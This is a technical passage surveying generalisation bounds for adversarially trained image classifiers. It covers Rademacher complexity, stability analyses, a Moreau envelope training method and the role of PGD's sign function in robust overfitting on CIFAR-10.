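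*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a residual network on CIFAR-10 whose robust accuracy is about 96% on training images and 47% on test images. A valid upper bound on the gap between this network's test and training error rates must therefore be at least about 0.49, while a bound of 1 or more holds for any classifier. To help explain robust overfitting, a bound should also be clearly larger for a late checkpoint than for an early one.

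### Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions measures how well its members can fit random labels. Give each of the $n$ training examples $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, find the function that correlates best with the signs, and average over the signs:

$$\mathcal R(H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(z_i)\Big].$$

For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\tau$, every model in the class has a generalisation gap of at most

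$$2\mathcal R(H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\tau)}{2n}},$$

where $H$ contains the losses of all the models. The theorem holds for any bounded loss, so one can insert the worst-case loss and obtain a bound on the robust gap. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\tau=0.05$ the second term is only 0.018, so nearly everything depends on the complexity. This is the measure of memorisation that Tian's theorem on local dispersion lacked.

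Yin and colleagues compute the complexity for linear classifiers under L-infinity attacks. By the dual-norm formula, the worst-case margin is $y\,w^\top x-\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The attack's part is the same for every example, so in the definition above it is multiplied by the sum of the random signs, which typically has size $\sqrt n$. Half the time this sum is negative, and the classifier that fits the signs best can then profit from a large $\|w\|_1$. If the weights satisfy $\|w\|_2\le W$, their L1 norm can reach $W\sqrt d$, and the attack adds at most

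$$\frac{\epsilon W\sqrt d}{2\sqrt n}$$

to the complexity. If instead $\|w\|_1\le W$, the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks in any $L_p$ norm. According to the restatement in *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the complexity under attack is at least as large as both the clean complexity and the added term above divided by $\sqrt2$. The dependence on dimension is therefore a property of the linear class, not the result of a loose proof.

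The added term can still be small compared with the clean complexity. With L2-bounded weights, the clean complexity is about $W\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$, and the L2 length of an image also grows as $\sqrt d$. If pixel values are typically about 0.5 and $\epsilon=8/255$, the attack raises the complexity by about 3%, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a much larger generalisation gap under attack. The theorem matters more for data whose L2 length stays fixed as the dimension grows.

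In experiments, Yin and colleagues found that the robust gap grew with the dimension and that an L1 penalty could reduce the robust generalisation error. They contrast their result with earlier work showing that the VC dimension, another classical measure of capacity, does not increase for linear classifiers under attack and so does not reflect the difficulty.

### Surrogates and coverings for networks

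The proof for linear models works because the dual-norm formula separates the attack from the input, but a network has no such formula. The usual complexity proof for networks removes one layer at a time, but the inner maximisation applies to all the layers together and cannot be split layer by layer.

Yin and colleagues replace the worst-case loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer by a surrogate loss that is never smaller. The surrogate comes from a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution gives an upper limit on how much any perturbation in the ball can change the network's scores. If the first layer's weights have a bounded L1 norm, the resulting generalisation bound has no explicit dependence on dimension. However, the bound is the sum of the surrogate's training loss and a complexity term, so it is poor when the surrogate greatly overestimates the true worst-case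 loss, even if the complexity term is small.

A covering argument keeps the true worst-case loss. It chooses a finite set of networks so that, for every network in the class, one member of the set has a loss within $r$ of that network's at every point of every training example's ball. The two networks' worst-case losses on an example then differ by at most $r$, even if their maximisers are far apart. The size of the finite set bounds the complexity. The set usually has to be larger than in ordinary training, because the losses must be close throughout the balls and not just at the $n$ training inputs. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists extensions of Rademacher bounds to two-layer networks, one-step attacks and deep networks.

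Such bounds are unlikely to fall between 0.49 and 1 for a real network. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that classical techniques had produced vacuous bounds for deep networks even without an attack. The bounds also hold for every network in the class, so, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues point out, they cannot distinguish between training algorithms. For the same reason, they are identical for all checkpoints of a run. One could recompute the bound from the norms of the weights at each checkpoint, but it would then reflect only growth in the weights.

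### Stability and the price of a jump

Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure. Suppose two networks are trained with the same random choices on training sets that differ in a single example. The procedure is uniformly stable with constant $s$ if the expected losses of the two networks differ by at most $s$ on every input, for every such pair of training sets. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $s$. Replacing a training example with another turns it into an ordinary test example, so the expected gap equals the average effect of such a replacement on its loss.

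*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the worst-case loss. It starts from the inequality of Liu and colleagues, which allows the gradient to jump by $\kappa=2\epsilon C_{\theta x}$ between neighbouring weights, and calls a loss approximately smooth if it satisfies this inequality. Let $G$ be the maximum length of the weight gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $D_t$ the distance between the weights of the two runs after $t$ steps. The paper assumes that the worst-case loss is convex in the weights and that $\eta\le1/C_{\theta\theta}$.

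In most steps both runs use the same example. If the loss were smooth, such a step could not move the runs apart. Here the two gradients may differ by an extra $\kappa$, so

$$D_{t+1}\le D_t+\eta\kappa.$$

With probability $1/n$ the step uses the example that differs, and the distance can grow by $2\eta G$. Averaging the two cases, adding up $T$ steps and multiplying by $G$ to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss gives

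$$\text{gap}\le G\,\eta\,T\left(\kappa+\frac{2G}{n}\right).$$

With more data, the differing example makes up a smaller fraction of the training set, so the second term shrinks. The term $\kappa$ does not change, because it comes from the examples the two runs share.

The recursion does not account for two runs moving back together, as happens in the jump example from the section on weight changes. The worst-case loss there is $\epsilon^2+\epsilon|\theta|$, and with $\epsilon=0.5$ the constant $\kappa$ is 1. Suppose two runs start at $\theta=0.001$ and $\theta=-0.001$ with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step they are at $-0.049$ and $0.049$, so the distance between them has grown from 0.002 to 0.098, just under the bound of 0.102. After the next step both are back where they started. The distance keeps alternating between these two values, while the bound grows by 0.1 at every step.

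Jumps can accumulate for other losses. Xiao, Fan and colleagues construct approximately smooth losses for which the distance between the runs grows at least in proportion to $\kappa\eta\sqrt T$. They conclude that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between $\epsilon\sqrt T$ and $\epsilon T$. The lower rate does not follow from the distance between the runs, because two distant weight vectors can have the same loss.

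### How large the stability bound is, and when it grows

Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs takes about 78,000 updates, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives $\eta T=780$. If $G=1$, the part of the bound that depends on $n$ is about 0.03. For the whole bound to stay below 1, $\kappa$ would have to be below about 0.0012. At $\epsilon=8/255$, changing an image from all black to all white could then change the weight gradient by at most 0.02. A network whose weight gradient depends so little on its input could hardly learn from images. The calculation also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Xiao, Fan and colleagues have a version for non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to shrink as $1/t$ and still has a term that more data cannot remove.

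The bound does increase with training time. Adding a standard bound on the optimisation error gives an optimal stopping time of

$$T^*=\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\eta\sqrt{G\kappa+2G^2/n}},$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$ are the initial and the best weights. With plentiful data, a fourfold increase in $\epsilon$ halves this time. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a constant learning rate and radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster when $\epsilon$ was larger, as the theory suggests.

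The usual learning rate schedule is a harder test of the bound. Xiao, Fan and colleagues also trained with a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50, and robust overfitting began at around epoch 100. When the rate varies, the bound is proportional to the sum of the rates over all steps. It orders the checkpoints correctly but gets the timing wrong, because almost 95% of that sum has accumulated by epoch 100 and the bound rises by only 5.5% over the second half of training, when test accuracy declines.

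Later papers use the same recursion. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of probabilistic robustness, includes it in its stability analysis. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends it to several agents that train on separate data and share their weights with neighbours. With $K$ agents and $N$ examples each, $KN$ replaces $n$, and the $\kappa$ term is unchanged. In a test of the theory on logistic regression with ten agents, ten examples per agent and 200 features, the robust gap grew with both $\epsilon$ and training time.

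But those experiments used L2 attacks, and Kanai and colleagues proved that under such attacks the worst-case loss of a linear classifier is smooth except where the weights are all zero, so the gradient has no jumps elsewhere for $\kappa$ to describe. Fitting 100 examples with 200 features could produce a growing gap by itself.

### Other terms for the same convex problem

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) treats the worst-case loss as an arbitrary convex loss with kinks and applies a general bound for such losses. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) keeps approximate smoothness but uses on-average stability, which averages over training sets and replaced examples instead of taking the worst ones. The table compares the bounds for a constant learning rate, without numerical factors. Here $\sigma$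 is the standard deviation of the gradient between examples, and $r$ is the excess robust risk at the start of training.

| Analysis | Term that more data do not reduce | Term that falls as $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | $G^2\eta\sqrt T$ | $G^2\eta T/n$ |
| Xiao, Fan and colleagues | $G\kappa\eta T$ | $G^2\eta T/n$ |
| Wang, Liu and Gao | $G\kappa\eta T$ | $\big(G\sigma\eta T+G^{1.5}\sqrt\kappa\,\eta T+G\sqrt{r\eta T}\big)/n$ |

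Xiao, Fan and colleagues object that Xing and colleagues' bound does not depend on $\epsilon$, so it stays large even as $\epsilon$ goes to zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. For long runs, Xing and colleagues' bound is smaller than Xiao, Fan and colleagues' bound, because $\sqrt T$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $\kappa$ is 1% of $G$, the bounds cross at about 10,000 steps. Both hold under convexity, so one can use whichever is lower.

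The term in $\sqrt T$ can approach zero as $n$ grows if the learning rate and the number of steps depend on $n$. Xing and colleagues consider $T=n^2$ and $\eta=n^{-3/2}$, but call this choice impractical. For CIFAR-10, with one example per step, it would require 50,000 epochs at a learning rate of about $9\times10^{-8}$.

They propose adding Gaussian noise to both weights and inputs before each attack, so that training rarely lands near a kink. They prove that this helps in linear regression and two kinds of linear classification, assuming Gaussian inputs. They also identify a source of instability late in training, when the network fits an example almost perfectly, so the input gradient nearly vanishes and the attack has no preferred direction. This could distinguish late checkpoints from early ones, but their general bound includes no quantity that measures it.

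The data-dependent bound improves only the part that already shrinks with $n$. Its convex version also covers only a single pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 appears after about 100 passes. Its advantage is that $\sigma$ and $r$ change with the data. Wang, Liu and Gao tested this by poisoning both training and test images with small perturbations meant to undermine adversarial training. Stronger poisoning of CIFAR-100 lowered robust test accuracy and narrowed the robust gap on the poisoned data. A small gap is therefore evidence of robustness only if the training error is also low.

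### An algorithm without the extra term

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues change the training algorithm so that the $\kappa$ term disappears. Their method, Moreau envelope-$\mathcal A$, keeps a second copy $u$ of the weights and repeats two steps. It first trains $\theta$ on the average worst-case loss plus a penalty,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n M_i(\theta)+\frac p2\|\theta-u\|_2^2,$$

where $M_i$ is the worst-case loss on example $i$. It then moves $u$ part of the way towards the result. The best weights for the combined problem are the same as for the original one.

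For convex losses, the penalty gives the first step a single minimiser. Changing one training example moves this minimiser by at most $2G/(np)$, even if the loss has kinks. The minimum value is a smooth function of $u$, so the usual stability argument applies to the second step. The resulting generalisation gap is of order $G^2\eta T/n$, as in ordinary training, except that $\eta$ is now the step size for $u$. The approach also works for non-convex losses if their ordinary version is smooth and $p$ is large enough.

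The guarantee requires the first step to come within a distance of order $1/(pn)$ of its minimiser. For losses with kinks, the standard guarantee for stochastic gradient descent is that the squared distance to the minimiser falls as one over the number of gradient steps. Reaching the required accuracy could take on the order of $n^2$ gradient steps, the same number that made Xing and colleagues' schedule impractical.

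In practice the method reduced robust overfitting without such precision. This is suggestive, but the benefit may come from averaging for reasons unrelated to kinks, since $u$ is a running average of the weights. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues note that stochastic weight averaging, an existing remedy, plays a similar role.

### The expansiveness of the attack

Tian objects that approximate smoothness does not depend on the attack. Any rule that stays in the ball gets the same constant $2\epsilon C_{\theta x}$, including one that leaves every input unchanged. Yet the choice of attack matters, and robust overfitting does not require the exact maximiser. Tian trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three steps of PGD, and the network's test error against the same three-step attack rose after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100.

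Tian's analysis replaces the exact maximiser by the attack algorithm that training actually uses. Let $\pi(x,y;\theta)$ be its output. Its expansiveness is

$$q_c=\sup\frac{\|\pi(x,y;\theta)-\pi(x,y;\theta')\|_2}{\|\theta-\theta'\|_2},$$

over all examples and all pairs of weights more than $c$ apart. Local dispersion concerns the attack's sensitivity to its starting point, while expansiveness concerns its sensitivity to the weights. With $c=0$, this is the Lipschitz constant that Kanai and colleagues used. A positive $c$ keeps it finite even if the attack jumps, because two perturbed inputs are never more than $2\epsilon\sqrt d$ apart under L-infinity.

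On a shared example, the distance between the two runs now grows by a factor instead of a fixed amount:

$$D_{t+1}\le\big(1+\eta C_{\theta\theta}+\eta\,q_c\,C_{\theta x}\big)D_t.$$

The runs start together and separate only when the differing example comes up, so the resulting bound is proportional to $1/n$:

$$\mathbb E[D_T]\le\frac{2G}{nC_{\theta\theta}}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2+\frac{q_cC_{\theta x}}{C_{\theta\theta}}\right)^t.$$

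The factor $1/n$, which Tian presents as an advantage over approximate smoothness, comes with exponential growth in the number of steps. Even if the attack does not respond to the weights ($q_c=0$), the sum exceeds 50,000 after 15 steps, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390. For convex losses the 2 becomes a 1, which helps only if $q_cC_{\theta x}/C_{\theta\theta}$ is not much larger than $1/T$. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable $c$ exists. If $c$ has to shrink as $n$ grows, $q_c$ may rise and cancel the benefit of more data.

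The bound also does not account for how the attack changes during training. Tian defines expansiveness as a supremum over all weights, so $q_c$ is the same at every checkpoint, and only the number of steps differs between early and late training. Measuring how strongly the attack responds to small weight changes at successive checkpoints would address robust overfitting more directly.

### The sign function

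For PGD, Tian bounds the expansiveness in terms of how abruptly the attack transforms the input gradient before each step. The usual transformation is the sign function, which jumps at zero, so this bound is infinite and only the crude limit $2\epsilon\sqrt d/c$ remains. When sign-based PGD also measures the test loss, Tian's bound on the gap approaches a positive constant as $n$ grows:

$$\left(1-\frac{\delta}{D_{\max}}\right)2\epsilon\sqrt d\,L_x.$$

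Here $\delta$ is the largest expected distance between two runs whose training sets differ in one example, $D_{\max}$ is an upper limit on that distance, and $L_x$ limits how fast the loss changes with the input. The bound rises as $\delta$ falls, which Tian sees as a conflict between stability and the size of the ball. The conflict comes from the proof technique, because if $\delta$ is zero, the two runs always produce the same network and the true gap is zero.

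Tian tested the role of the sign function by replacing it with $\tanh(\gamma g)$ for each component $g$ of the input gradient. This function is nearly identical to the sign when $\gamma$ is large and becomes smoother as $\gamma$ decreases. Training on CIFAR-10 led to robust overfitting after epoch 100 with $\gamma=10^5$, but not with $\gamma=10$. The generalisation gap and clean test error both fell as $\gamma$ decreased. Using the raw gradient also kept the gap small throughout training.

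But smoothing also weakens the attack. If a gradient component is 0.001, $\tanh(\gamma g)$ is about 0.01 for $\gamma=10$, so the pixel moves by 1% of the step size. With $\gamma=10^5$, it moves by the full step. Networks trained with small $\gamma$ or with raw gradients remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD even on their training images. Their small gaps and better clean accuracy may simply come from training that was closer to ordinary training.

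A second set of experiments used the steepest-ascent step under different $L_p$ norms, still projecting onto the L-infinity ball. With $p=2$ the step follows the gradient scaled to length one, and as $p$ grows it approaches the sign function. Tian adjusted the step sizes so that the $L_p$ balls containing the steps had equal volume. Nearly every $p\ge1.3$ tested produced a gap of more than 30 percentage points, while $p=1$ generalised well. Severe overfitting therefore does not require the sign function.

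Tian attributes the trend to a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the gradient transformation, which increases with $p$. The bound is misleading at $p=1$ because the transformation has no finite Lipschitz constant there. Each step changes only the colour value with the largest gradient, and switches abruptly from one value to another where two tie for largest. Attack strength more easily explains the good result at $p=1$, since each step changes only one of an image's 3,072 colour values.

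A strong attack without the sign function would help separate the two explanations. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) proposes RGD, an attack that tracks an unclipped perturbation and so turns the constrained search into an unconstrained one. If training with an equally strong but smoother attack still led to robust overfitting, the sign function would be an unlikely cause.
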